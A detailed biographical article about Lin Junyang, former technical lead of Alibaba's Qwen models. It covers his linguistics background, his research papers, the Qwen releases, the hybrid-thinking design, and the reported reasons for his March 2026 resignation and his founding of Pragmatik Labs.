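# Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), former technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models

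## Who is Lin Junyang, and how did he get from linguistics to AI research?

Lin Junyang (林俊旸, born in 1993), also known as Justin Lin, is a Chinese artificial intelligence researcher who was the technical lead of Qwen, a family of AI models developed by the e-commerce and cloud computing company Alibaba. He signs his papers Junyang Lin. He resigned from Alibaba in March 2026 and in August announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company working on AI agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and keep working until a task is done. As of December 2026, he is best known as its founder. In November, Bloomberg reported that the company had raised money at a valuation of $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026).

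### Qwen and the terms around it

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and developers usually measure a model's size by how many it has. Alibaba launched its language model in April 2023 as Tongyi Qianwen, and the short name Qwen now covers a range of models and the team that builds them. Some of the models are multimodal, meaning that they handle more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. Most are open-weight, meaning that Alibaba publishes the parameters and anyone can download and run the model under a licence that may set conditions. Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) reports more than a billion downloads and over 200,000 models that other people have derived from Qwen.

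Developers train such models in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns general patterns from large amounts of data. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason or use tools. Most of Lin's research at Alibaba before Qwen was on pretraining.

He did that research at DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute. Late in 2022, Alibaba moved the institute's language and vision teams into its cloud division and formed Tongyi Lab, which later housed the Qwen team.

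### Education

According to Huxiu's *上海抢走林俊旸* (2026), Lin took his first degree in the English department of the University of International Relations, where he also studied Japanese, Russian, German and French. He then took a master's in foreign linguistics and applied linguistics at Peking University, where he researched natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language) and multimodal learning. Caixin Global gives the same two subjects in the same order.

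Some web profiles instead give him a computer science degree from Peking University, but the linguistics account has better support, including from Lin himself. On his GitHub page, he lists as a "fun fact" that he "was a student who majored in linguistics". In August 2026 remarks about his company's name, quoted by Huxiu, he said he took up linguistics because a friend had recommended pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. He later moved on to computational linguistics and natural language processing.

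His early papers support this. *Semantic-Unit-Based Dilated Convolution for Multi-Label Text Classification* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2018) lists two Peking University affiliations for him, first the School of Foreign Languages and then a computational linguistics laboratory in the School of EECS (electronics and computer science). None of his four co-authors has both. The laboratory affiliation shows where he worked, not necessarily where he took a degree, and it may well be the source of the claim that he has a computer science degree. In a paper from the following year, he lists the School of Foreign Languages and Alibaba, but no computer science department.

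The papers cover only his time at Peking University. The evidence for his undergraduate years is the press accounts, which do not conflict. His speaker biography on *Junyang Lin*, a page by the conference organiser AI Engineer, mentions only that he studied at Peking University, which fits either version.

### Student papers at Peking University

Lin published a great deal as a student. The *Junyang Lin* page on dblp, the main computer science bibliography, lists eleven conference papers for 2018. Two of them, on retrieving 3D objects from depth images, share no co-authors with the others and are almost certainly by someone else with the same name. The other nine are about language: three on summarisation, three on translation, and one each on text classification, dialogue and making generated text less monotonous.

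Xu Sun, of the computational linguistics laboratory, co-authored all nine papers. Shuming Ma co-authored six and Xuancheng Ren four. Qi Su, of the School of Foreign Languages, also co-authored four, the same four computing papers on which Lin is first author.

One of the four is Lin, Sun and colleagues (2018), *Global Encoding for Abstractive Summarization*. Abstractive summarisation means writing a short summary in new words, as opposed to copying out the most important sentences. The usual tool at the time was a sequence-to-sequence model, which turns one string of symbols into another and has two halves. An encoder converts each word of the source text into a vector (a list of numbers), written hᵢ for the word at position i. A decoder then produces the summary one word at a time. Before each new word, a mechanism called attention gives every source position a weight α and adds up the weighted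 vectors, so that the decoder draws mostly on the relevant part of the text:

cₜ = Σᵢ αₜ,ᵢ hᵢ

These models often repeated words. Given a news item about the Palestinian movement Fatah choosing Mahmoud Abbas as its presidential candidate, the standard model wrote that Fatah "officially officially elects abbas as candidate for candidate". Attention kept returning to words that already had a high weight.

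Lin and his co-authors put a filter between the two halves. It works in three steps:

1. A convolution, which is a small window sliding along the text, combines each word's vector with those of its neighbours and so picks up short phrases.
2. Self-attention compares every position with every other one, which brings in the rest of the text.
3. A squashing function σ turns the result, g, into numbers between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the original vectors by them: h̃ = h ⊙ σ(g).

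A number close to 0 removes almost all the information at that point before the decoder can use it, while a number close to 1 lets the information through.

One of their examples is a Chinese news item reporting that a Starbucks Americano costs 21 yuan in China and the equivalent of 12 yuan in the United States. The standard model's summary was "Starbucks China Americano in China". With the filter, the model gave the story's main point, that a Starbucks Americano is 75% more expensive in China.

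They tested the method on 2.4 million short posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and on 3.8 million English news sentences with their headlines. They scored the results with ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a machine summary shares with a human one. On the Chinese data, the filter raised the score from 23.1 to 26.9, well above the best earlier system's 24.2. On the English data, it raised the score from 16.3 to 18.0, slightly above the best earlier system's 17.6. They ran the experiments on an NVIDIA 1080Ti, a graphics card made for gamers.

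The classification paper from the same year uses similar machinery to attach several topic labels to one text. Lin and colleagues first checked whether attention helped with this task, and it hardly did. F1, a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, was 0.866 without attention and 0.868 with it. They reasoned that people do not label a text word by word. In a sentence about boys enjoying a game of basketball, the labels depend on a couple of larger ideas, which they called "semantic units" and which tend to be found in phrases or whole sentences. They therefore used convolutions with gaps in the window, which span longer stretches of text, and designed the decoder to use these larger units before the single words. F1 rose to 0.882.

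### KOBE: product descriptions for Taobao

Lin finished his master's in 2019 and joined DAMO Academy, where, according to Huxiu, he started as a senior algorithm engineer. His early work was on language processing for uses such as search and recommendation.

The best documented example is KOBE, described in *Towards Knowledge-Based Personalized Product Description Generation in E-commerce* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2019). Lin shares first authorship with Qibin Chen of Tsinghua University. Sellers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, mostly wrote their product descriptions by hand. KOBE generates descriptions and tailors them to the reader. It too has an encoder and a decoder, but it is a Transformer, the attention-based design that has since become standard for language models.

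KOBE takes a product's title and adds to each word's vector another vector representing the type of customer and the aspect to stress, such as appearance or function. It then looks up the title's words in CN-DBpedia, a large Chinese knowledge base, and randomly picks five of the facts it finds. A separate encoder encodes these facts, and bidirectional attention links them to the title before the decoder starts writing. For a resin lamp, the "appearance" setting produces a sentence about a lifelike hand-carved lotus, while "function" produces one about transparency and soft light.

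Chen and colleagues trained the system on 2.1 million descriptions from Taobao. They report a 9.7% improvement in BLEU, a score for overlap with human-written text, but their tables do not quite match that figure. The plain Transformer scored 7.2. Adding the aspect and the customer type raised the score to 8.2, a gain of 14%, while the complete system with the outside facts scored 7.6, a gain of under 6%. The facts did add variety, as the complete system produced nearly twice as many distinct four-word sequences as the plain one. Human judges slightly preferred it, by 3.80 to 3.67 on a five-point scale. Alibaba deployed the system in "Guess You Like", the recommendations on the front page of the Taobao app.

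### M6: images, Chinese text and scale

By 2020 Lin had moved on to models that combine images with language. dblp lists him that year as first author of InterBERT, a pretrained model of this kind. A much larger project followed in March 2021. *M6* ("Multi-Modality to Multi-Modality Multitask Mega-transformer") presented what was then the largest pretrained model in Chinese (Lin, Men et al., 2021). Lin is the first of its 25 authors and shares equal credit with Rui Men and An Yang.

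Most work of this type used English data, so the team collected its own 1.9 terabytes of images and 292 gigabytes of text from encyclopedias, forums, web pages and shop listings. Earlier models, including InterBERT, first ran a program to detect the objects in a picture. This suited Alibaba's material badly because over 90% of a sample of a million shopping images contained fewer than five objects. M6 instead cuts the picture into patches and puts them before the words in a single sequence. One Transformer then trains on several tasks at once, such as restoring missing words, continuing a text and describing a picture.

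The team built M6 in three sizes, with 327 million, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, with 1,024 parallel sub-networks, or "experts", in each mixture-of-experts layer. A small gating network sends each piece of text to only a few experts, so most of the parameters are unused at any given moment. Lin and his co-authors found that this version matched the 10-billion-parameter model in a half to a third of the training time. They noted that the comparison was not yet fair, because the 10-billion-parameter model had an advantage from earlier training on plain text.

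On a Chinese test of questions about pictures, an ordinary Transformer scored 66.8%, the smallest M6 71.0%, and the 10-billion-parameter version 74.7%, though the test had only 200 items and people graded the answers. At matching product photos to search phrases, the smallest M6 scored 90.2% and InterBERT 81.8%. The team also trained M6 to generate pictures, including one of camouflage high heels, a product that did not exist. All the scored tests used the two smaller models, so they are little evidence of what the 100-billion-parameter version could do.

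The next paper focused on model size. In October 2021, *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang et al., 2021) reported pretraining a model with ten trillion parameters on 512 graphics processors in about ten days. Lin is again first author, equally with An Yang. The obstacle was memory, since a model that large does not fit on so few processors, and moving its parameters in and out of slower memory wastes time.

Their answer is a training scheme called "Pseudo-to-Real". In the "Pseudo" stage, all the layers of the network share one set of weights, so a network of L layers needs only 1/L of the memory for its weights, and training runs much faster. In the "Real" stage, every layer gets its own copy of those weights, and the copies then change independently. To decide when to switch, the team would try the Real stage for about half an hour, go back, train for the same time in the Pseudo stage, and compare how fast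 the error fell. In a trial with a 1.4-billion-parameter network, the Pseudo version processed 248 samples a second and the Real one 48.

Lin and colleagues report that the ten-trillion-parameter model predicted text better than its predecessor, which had about a tenth as many parameters. The larger model was mainly an engineering achievement, showing how large a model could be trained on a fixed amount of hardware.

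### OFA and Chinese CLIP

The next model in the M6 series was a small one called OFA, short for "One For All". It was meant to do many different jobs without special parts for each (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022). Lin is fourth of the paper's ten authors, after Peng Wang, An Yang and Rui Men.

OFA returns to the sequence-to-sequence setup of Lin's student papers and extends it to pictures by using a shared vocabulary for text, pictures and positions. Words are split into common fragments, as usual. A picture that the model has to produce becomes a grid of codes, one for each patch, with 16 by 16 codes for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. A position in a picture becomes four "location tokens", the coordinates of two opposite corners of a box. Any task then consists of reading one sequence and writing another, and a plain instruction specifies the task. For example, the model writes a caption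 when asked "What does the image describe?" and four location tokens when asked which region a phrase describes.

A single training objective therefore covers everything. For an input x, an instruction s and a correct output y, training minimises

L = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎, x, s)

The model should give a high probability to each correct symbol in turn, given the input, the instruction and the preceding symbols. In classification, the model can write a label that is not on the list, so the team had to add a search procedure that allows only valid answers.

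OFA came in five sizes, from 33 million to 930 million parameters. It was trained on 20 million image-text pairs, all public, whereas SimVLM, a model of similar size, was trained on 1.8 billion. OFA still answered questions about pictures more accurately (82.0% against 80.3%) and beat the best earlier systems at captioning.

Lin had a more prominent part in *Chinese CLIP* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2022). He is listed third but is a co-first author with An Yang and Junshu Pan. CLIP, a model the American company OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for pictures and one for text. Training pushes the vectors of a picture and its caption together and those of mismatched pairs apart, so a user can search for images with words. Translating Chinese queries into English for CLIP worked poorly on data from Chinese websites, and training a Chinese version from scratch would have required a lot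 of good data.

The team started with OpenAI's image encoder and an existing Chinese text encoder. They first froze the image encoder and trained only the text encoder until it stopped improving. Then they trained both, so that the model could also learn what images on Chinese websites look like. They used about 200 million image-text pairs, mostly from two public collections, and produced five models with between 77 million and 958 million parameters.

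On MUGE, a search test drawn from Chinese shopping sites, the largest Chinese CLIP model scored 78.8 without any training on the test's data. The score averages how often the right match appears in the first one, five and ten results. At the next size down, where a direct comparison is possible, Chinese CLIP scored 76.1 and the best earlier Chinese model scored 69.5. Results on another test, COCO-CN, are weaker evidence because the training data included machine-translated material from the English collection that COCO-CN is based on. Yang and colleagues point this out and print the affected scores in grey.

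### What carried over to Qwen

The clearest link between these projects and Qwen is that many of the same people worked on them. According to the author lists in dblp, eight of OFA's ten authors also co-wrote the first Qwen technical report in 2023: Lin, Peng Wang, An Yang, Rui Men, Shuai Bai, Jianxin Ma, and the more senior Zhou Chang and Zhou Jingren. Xuancheng Ren, Lin's co-author from Peking University, was also an author of the report. Jinze Bai, its first-listed author, had worked on the ten-trillion-parameter M6.

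There is less evidence that Lin's earlier ideas carried over to Qwen. Caixin Global describes his work at DAMO Academy as groundwork for Qwen's multimodal and large-scale design, which is plausible but general. The closest thing to a specific example is Qwen's first image model, which *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The paper shares five authors with OFA, including Lin, and came out a year and a half later. Both models can locate the part of a picture that a phrase describes, which Qwen-VL learned from images with captions and bounding boxes. This overlap makes it likely that Qwen-VL drew somewhat on OFA, but it doesn't prove that the two share a design.

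## How did he come to lead Qwen, and what was his part in it?

OFA and Qwen share authors because the Qwen team used to go by the name "M6 & OFA Team", according to the home page of Jianxin Ma, who worked on both. Lin was therefore already a prominent member of the group when it turned to Qwen. Press accounts conflict on when he began to lead it.

### When he became technical lead

Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) reports that Alibaba appointed Lin head of the Qwen project in 2022, reporting to Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab. The longer profile from Caixin Global puts the appointment late that year, when the company formed Tongyi Lab. Both dates come from AI-generated summaries published with the articles and need support from other sources, because the profile's summary gives two different wrong years for Lin's resignation.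 *今年最火90后* (2026), from the Chinese venture capital news site 投资界, also says he became technical lead at the end of 2022, but other accounts say 2023.

The business news outlet 36Kr also gives 2022, but its explanation cannot be right. According to Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English adaptation of 36Kr's report, Lin took over that year after the previous head of Qwen's technology, Zhou Chang, left.

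Zhou Chang was still at Alibaba well after that. In 2024 the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 passed on reports that he had resigned but had not yet left. According to TechNode's *ByteDance recruits Alibaba's large model leader amid dispute* (2024), rumours of his exit began in July, and by October he had reportedly joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Chang (周畅)* (2026) describes him as Qwen's technical lead until 2024.

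The research papers are also evidence that Zhou was there. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives as its contact an Alibaba email address made up of the surname Zhou and the initials Z.C., which is almost certainly his. The first Qwen-VL paper (2023) names him as corresponding author. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, July 2024) still lists both him and Lin.

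After that, the order of names changed, and Lin appeared at or near the end. The last places on a machine learning paper usually go to senior people, unless the list is alphabetical. The Qwen-VL paper ends with Lin, Zhou Chang and Zhou Jingren, in that order. Lin is last on the Qwen2.5-VL report of February 2025. The dblp entries for Qwen3-Omni, in September 2025, and for two speech models, in January 2026, end with Zhou Jingren and Lin.

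Lin most likely received a leading post on the project in late 2022, under or alongside Zhou Chang, and became the sole technical lead when Zhou Chang left in 2024. 36Kr seems to have treated these two steps as one. Lin's exact position between late 2022 and 2024 remains unclear. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls Lin key to the release of the open-weight models "from 2024 onwards", which fits this sequence.

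In 2025 Alibaba promoted Lin, then 32, to P10, a senior rank on its technical career ladder. Caixin and the Chinese outlet LatePost report that he was the youngest employee to reach it, while 36Kr calls him one of the youngest. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* includes English translations of the LatePost and 36Kr reports.

### The main releases

Alibaba opened Qwen to invited testers in April 2023 as a closed service. It first changed direction that August, when it released the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. A 14-billion-parameter model followed in September, free for commercial use. Bai and colleagues trained these models on up to 3 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the larger model scored 66.3. Meta's Llama 2 scored 55.0 at a similar size and 69.8 with 70 billion parameters.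 Qwen still trailed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

By December 2023 the open models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and separate models handled images and audio. The family still comes in many sizes and handles several kinds of data. Zhou Chang was still on the team in March 2024, when it released its first open mixture-of-experts model. Qwen2 followed in mid-2024, and its largest model scored 84.2 on MMLU. Yu Wan, a team member, dates Qwen2.5 to September 2024, so it was the first main series released after the reports of Zhou Chang's exit.

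The team next worked on reasoning. In a June 2025 talk, transcribed in AI Engineer's *The Future of Qwen*, Lin described how they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards based on the results. During this training, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from about 65 to 80. The team called the resulting reasoning model QwQ.

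Qwen3, released in April 2025, combined this work with the ordinary chat models. It was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, and supported 119 languages and dialects, up from 29. The first release had eight open-weight models, all under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use and modification. The largest has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that this model's base version beat that of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open model, on 14 of 15 tests with about a third of the parameters.

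Under Lin, the team also moved into areas that other groups at Tongyi Lab already covered. Qwen2.5-Omni, released in March 2025, takes in text, images, video and sound, and produces text and speech. Lin admitted in his talk that it had become worse at language and agent tasks than the team wanted. In August 2025, the team released Qwen-Image, which generates pictures. A person familiar with the matter told 36Kr that Lin had been trying since early 2025 to bring the language, image, video and code work together. The Qwen team proposed a merger with the lab's image and video generation team, Wanxiang, and built its own image model when the merger didn't happen.

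Alibaba released Qwen3.5, the last series of Lin's time there, on Lunar New Year's Eve in February 2026. Some executives were unhappy with it and, according to LatePost, called it a "half-finished product". On March 2, the day before Lin resigned, the team released four small versions for devices such as phones.

Cheng counts more than 400 open models since 2023, a figure that must include each size and variant separately. The core team had slightly more than 100 people, or a few hundred including the rest of Tongyi Lab. ByteDance's equivalent, Seed, reportedly had close to 2,000. More than one team member told 36Kr that Lin's leadership was a main reason they had achieved so much with fewer resources than their competitors. They spoke just after he resigned, when emotions in the team were high.

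### Hybrid thinking

Qwen3's most distinctive feature was what the team called hybrid thinking. Until then, users who wanted both quick answers and careful reasoning had to switch between Qwen2.5 and QwQ, but Qwen3 offered both in one model. In thinking mode, it writes out its reasoning before answering, exploring possibilities and checking its work, much like OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In non-thinking mode, it answers almost at once. Users choose the mode with a setting or an instruction in the prompt. Lin thought Qwen3 might be the first open model to combine both modes.

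The team built the two modes into the larger models in four stages of post-training:

1. It fine-tuned the model on long worked examples of reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and coding problems.
3. It fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, so that one set of parameters learned both behaviours.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, on a wide range of tasks.

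The smaller models learned from the larger ones, which gave better results than reinforcement learning and used less computation.

Users could also set a thinking budget, a cap on the number of tokens the model uses for reasoning. Lin gave the example of a problem that needs 8,000 tokens. With a budget of 32,000, the model finishes reasoning after 8,000 and answers, but a budget of 4,000 cuts the reasoning off halfway.

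A larger token budget takes more time and money, but it can greatly improve results on difficult problems. Lin reported that Qwen3 scored just over 40 on AIME 2024 with a very small budget and more than 80 with 32,000 tokens. He advised developers to find the smallest budget that met their needs. A developer who needs 95% accuracy and can reach it with 8,000 tokens has no reason to pay for more.

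### Why the team split the modes again

Three months later, the team went back to separate models. In July 2025 it released updated Qwen3 models, including the 30-billion and 235-billion-parameter ones, in pairs, with an Instruct version for direct answers and a Thinking version. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this "a reversal from Qwen 3 in April". In a single informal test, he also found that the new Thinking model drew a worse picture of a pelican on a bicycle than its Instruct partner.

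Lin explained the decision in a March 2026 essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, after leaving Alibaba. He writes that many people on the team began 2025 with an ambitious plan for one model with adjustable levels of reasoning effort, ideally set by the model itself to suit each question. He still considers this the right idea, but the training data made it difficult. He concedes that the team "did not get everything right" when it tried to merge the modes while also improving the data's quality and variety.

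The instruct and thinking modes need to behave differently. Businesses use instruct models for large volumes of repetitive work, such as labelling, rewriting and extracting information, and they want short, cheap answers in a fixed format. A thinking model should use more tokens on hard problems and try several approaches. Lin argues that if developers do not select the combined data carefully, the reasoning becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive.

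There was also a commercial reason, since many customers still wanted cheap, predictable models for batch processing and merging did not clearly help them. With separate models, the team could work on each one's data and training problems independently.

This is a first-hand account, and Lin had little to gain from admitting a mistake in one of his best-known projects, but it contains no measurements, so it does not show how much the merger reduced quality. He does not conclude that merging is hopeless, and points out that Anthropic combined the two modes in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that DeepSeek later did too. In his view, a good merger needs a smooth range of effort, and Qwen3 had mainly offered a switch between two behaviours.

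### Lin's part and his colleagues'

Lin directed the technical work but did not control the resources. TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026) describes him as leading key development work within Tongyi Lab, which Zhou Jingren headed. At a staff meeting after Lin resigned, Zhou answered questions about hiring quotas and the shortage of computing power.

Zhou Chang has a strong claim to credit for the early models. He joined Alibaba after a doctorate at Peking University and, according to 机器之心, led the team that designed M6 in 2020 and 2021. Lin was first author of the M6 papers, but that doesn't mean he was in charge. His prominence in the work on the Qwen models of 2023 and early 2024 doesn't mean he led that work either.

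Later, other people ran large parts of the work. Yu Bowen was responsible for post-training, which presumably included the stage that merged Qwen3's two modes. Hui Binyuan led the coding models until he left for Meta in January 2026, when Lin took over that work. Both had joined DAMO Academy in 2022 and helped train the first Qwen models. Liu Dayiheng's role is less certain. He is the reinforcement learning lead in both English versions of 36Kr's report, but the pretraining lead in another version.

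Lin's own part was mostly coordination. He set the overall technical direction, pushed for closer links between the teams and presented the results to developers abroad. People close to him told LatePost that he considered recruiting the most important duty of a small team's leader, and thought a leader who did not hire people better than himself had failed. Lin describes his role more modestly. He calls himself "the core maintainer of the Qwen Team" on his GitHub page, and his personal site lists the Qwen3 reports as selected work without mentioning that he led the team.

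The author lists show whom the team credited with contributing, but they give little further evidence of what each person did. The first Qwen report lists its 48 authors alphabetically by surname, so Jinze Bai's place at the top doesn't reflect how much he did. The Qwen2 and Qwen3 reports sort people by given name, which puts An Yang first and Lin in the middle, shortly after Zhou Jingren.

Papers are also weak evidence of dates, since they can appear long after the work was done. dblp lists a Chang Zhou as Lin's co-author on a May 2025 paper, months after Zhou Chang moved to ByteDance.

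Papers with fewer authors are more informative about who did what. Shuai Bai is first author of the Qwen2.5-VL report, and Jin Xu of the reports for both Omni models, which suggests that Bai led the work on vision and Xu the work on speech. Chujie Zheng is first author, and Lin last, of a paper on Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that Lin includes in his selected work. Lin's place on such papers probably means that he supervised more than he did daily research. His name is on twelve preprints from January 2026 alone, too many for one person to have done the main work on each.

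### Who was behind the open releases?

Lin often receives credit for Alibaba's decision to give its models away. AI Engineer's speaker biography says that he "championed downloadable weights" and permissive licences, but such biographies are promotional. Former members of Alibaba's model team told 36Kr that in 2023, when Chinese technology companies were debating whether to release their models, leaders including Zhou Chang and Lin pushed for it at Alibaba and carried it out. Insiders who spoke to Caixin Global instead credited Zhou Jingren with defining the strategy.

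These accounts can be reconciled. Zhou Jingren had the authority to approve a company policy, while Zhou Chang and Lin could argue for it and prepare the models. Zhou Chang was still on the team when the first open releases came out, so Lin cannot have been solely responsible for them.

Alibaba had its own business reasons for releasing free models. Cheng explains that they attract developers and companies, some of which then buy services from Alibaba Cloud. China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, presented open release across all sizes and types of model as an achievement of the company. But according to LatePost, some people at Alibaba worried that free models reduced the income from paid access.

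Lin's influence is clearest in how the team released its models. In his 2025 talk, he said the team offered many sizes because each one had users, down to the model with 0.6 billion parameters. It also supplied compressed versions in several formats, including one for Apple computers, and released most models under the Apache 2.0 license so that businesses could use them without asking permission. He said feedback from outside developers helped the team improve its models and encouraged it to build more.

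## Why did he leave Alibaba, and what is he building now?

Lin resigned in the first week of March 2026, while Tongyi Lab was reorganising its model teams. He gave no reason in his reported messages from that week. Most of the explanations come from unnamed people at Alibaba, and the best supported is that the new structure would have left him in charge of less.

### From resignation to farewell

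On the evening of March 2, the team released the small Qwen3.5 models. Elon Musk praised their "intelligence density" on X and Lin thanked him, according to APPSO's *前千问负责人林俊旸杀回来了* (2026). Lin submitted his resignation the next afternoon, according to a LatePost article translated by Geopolitechs. At 00:11 Beijing time on March 4, he posted on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." By four in the morning the post had more than 5,000 likes.

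Accounts differ on when his colleagues found out. LatePost reports that a small circle in the team heard soon after he resigned, while 36Kr, in Cheng's English version, says employees first learned of it on March 4. Both could be right if only a few people knew on the first evening. Caixin reports that Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, also resigned on March 4, and several younger researchers reportedly resigned that day too.

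Tongyi Lab called an emergency staff meeting for around midday. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, took questions with Zhou Jingren and the head of personnel, Jiang Fang, but the meeting ended without a clear answer about Lin's future. At about 2 p.m., Lin posted a message to his private contacts, telling his Qwen colleagues that everything was fine and that they should carry on as planned. He didn't say whether he was coming back, and 36Kr reported that senior management was still talking to him.

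On March 5, Wu confirmed the departure in an internal email. DoNews's *林俊旸* page (2026) says he promised to keep releasing open models, spend more on AI research and recruitment, and set up a group to support the foundation models, the large general models behind Alibaba's AI products. On March 7, Lin said goodbye on the messaging app WeChat, writing that without those few days he would never have known how many people loved him. He also felt that he had done right by his colleagues, Alibaba Cloud and Alibaba Group. DoNews adds that he encouraged his successors to keep going.

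### The plan to divide Qwen

In the most detailed account, LatePost reports that the resignation "likely has something to do with" a plan to break up the Qwen team, which had become nearly self-sufficient. Qwen had its own people for pretraining and post-training, and from mid-2025 it also built its own infrastructure team to maintain the systems that training runs on. Before that, Alibaba Cloud's PAI platform had done most of this work for several teams in the lab.

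Tongyi Lab planned to replace this arrangement with separate teams for pretraining, post-training, text, multimodal models and other functions. 36Kr adds that the lab would merge parts of the Qwen team with teams already doing similar work, such as Wanxiang for images and video and Bailing for speech. Everyone would stay in Tongyi Lab under Zhou Jingren, but Lin would be responsible for less.

The plan also went against his ideas about how to build models. LatePost reports that he had argued repeatedly over the previous year for bringing pretraining, post-training and infrastructure closer together. Among other companies, ByteDance organises work on its main Doubao models by training stage, while Tencent has put model training and infrastructure under one manager, Yao Shunyu.

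Alibaba had a practical reason to want a change, because Qwen's growth under Lin had led to a good deal of duplicated work. Besides its image generator, the team was building speech models, which were Bailing's job, and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Another group at the lab, led by Xu Zhuhong, was working on the same kind of robot model. Lin had said openly in October 2025 that he had set up a robotics team inside Qwen, according to 智东西's *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026).

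LatePost observes, though, that companies tend to reorganise their model teams after a clear setback, whereas Qwen's reputation and morale were both fairly strong. A member of Tongyi Lab had told the outlet that before the AI boom of 2023, the team developed largely unnoticed within the company and could concentrate on improving its models. By 2026 AI was central to Alibaba's plans, and its executives had much more reason to intervene.

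### Zhou Hao, computing power and open models

The arrival of Zhou Hao, a researcher from Google DeepMind, increased the tension. He had worked on Google's Gemini models and, according to his LinkedIn profile, led work on multi-step reinforcement learning for Gemini 3.0. A Qwen insider told 36Kr that Zhou Hao briefly joined Quark, another Alibaba AI business, in January 2026 before moving to Tongyi Lab. He reported directly to Zhou Jingren there.

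LatePost reported that Zhou Hao would take over post-training from Yu Bowen. There were also rumours that Zhou would get Lin's job, according to one English version of 36Kr's report, or become Lin's boss, according to the other. 36Kr found that Alibaba had not yet settled Zhou's formal role. Hiring Zhou put a senior outsider close to Lin's work, which fits the reorganisation account, but there is no good evidence that Alibaba had chosen him to replace Lin.

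The Qwen team's shortage of computing power was an older grievance. Insiders had told 36Kr before Lin resigned that it slowed their work. At the March 4 meeting, employees asked why Qwen ran short when outside customers, including startups building their own models, could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud. Zhou Jingren said that resources had long been tight and that the difference had several historical causes, which he didn't explain. He mentioned a broader plan but gave no details. This is good evidence that the team was frustrated, but nobody quoted in these reports says that the shortage made Lin leave.

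The remaining explanation is that people inside Alibaba worried free models were costing it paid sales. According to LatePost, Alibaba Cloud faced strong competition from Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance, which kept its models closed. Alibaba had also spent heavily competing for app users over the Lunar New Year, but the Qwen app did little to close the gap with Doubao.

凤凰AI研究院's *千问前负责人另起炉灶* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, goes further and links Lin's departure to disagreement over open models. That disagreement may be part of the background, but it seems unlikely to have been the immediate cause. The team had released open models the night before he resigned, and Wu promised more in an email two days after the resignation.

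### Management's answer, and whether Lin was forced out

Alibaba's executives told the meeting that they were expanding Qwen and that internal politics had nothing to do with it. Jiang said the changes were meant to bring in more people and resources, and that newcomers inevitably change the shape of a team. She conceded, "We didn't communicate this organizational change well enough." The executives called Qwen's foundation model the group's top priority and said Alibaba would now coordinate the models and their infrastructure at group level.

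Management explained what the company wanted without addressing what Lin stood to lose, so its account is compatible with LatePost's. Alibaba could give Qwen more staff and computing power overall while leaving Lin with a smaller part of it, and coordination from above would also have reduced the team's independence.

Rumours that Alibaba had pushed him out began almost at once, partly because a Qwen colleague, quoted by APPSO, replied that they knew leaving had not been his choice. 36Kr confirmed that Lin had submitted his own resignation, and that he and Alibaba had not finalised the details by March 4. LatePost reports that the decision surprised the company. That surprise and the continued talks suggest that executives did not want him gone.

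Lin may still have resigned under pressure. The colleague may have meant that the reorganisation left him no acceptable job, which fits both the remark and the reporting. A more dramatic account in APPSO's article has much weaker support. In it, Lin walked out of an internal meeting on March 3 over strategy and the reorganisation, and resigned the same day. The article came out five months later and gives no source for the scene.

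Lin has said little about why he left. He said that he was stepping down, that his colleagues should carry on, and that he had tried to do right by the people around him. The claims about the reduction in his responsibilities, the rivalry with other teams and the doubts about open models all come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Qwen after Lin

An investor told 36Kr in March that if the group really left, Qwen could fall at least six months to a year behind while Alibaba rebuilt the team. But Alibaba released new models within that time. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an August paper on agents that carry out long computer tasks, used Qwen3.7-Plus in its experiments. By August 12, a little over five months after Lin resigned, Alibaba had released Qwen3.8-Max. 凤凰AI研究院 calls it the company's largest and most capable model up to then, and reports that developers may customise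 it. Qwen4-Max followed in November.

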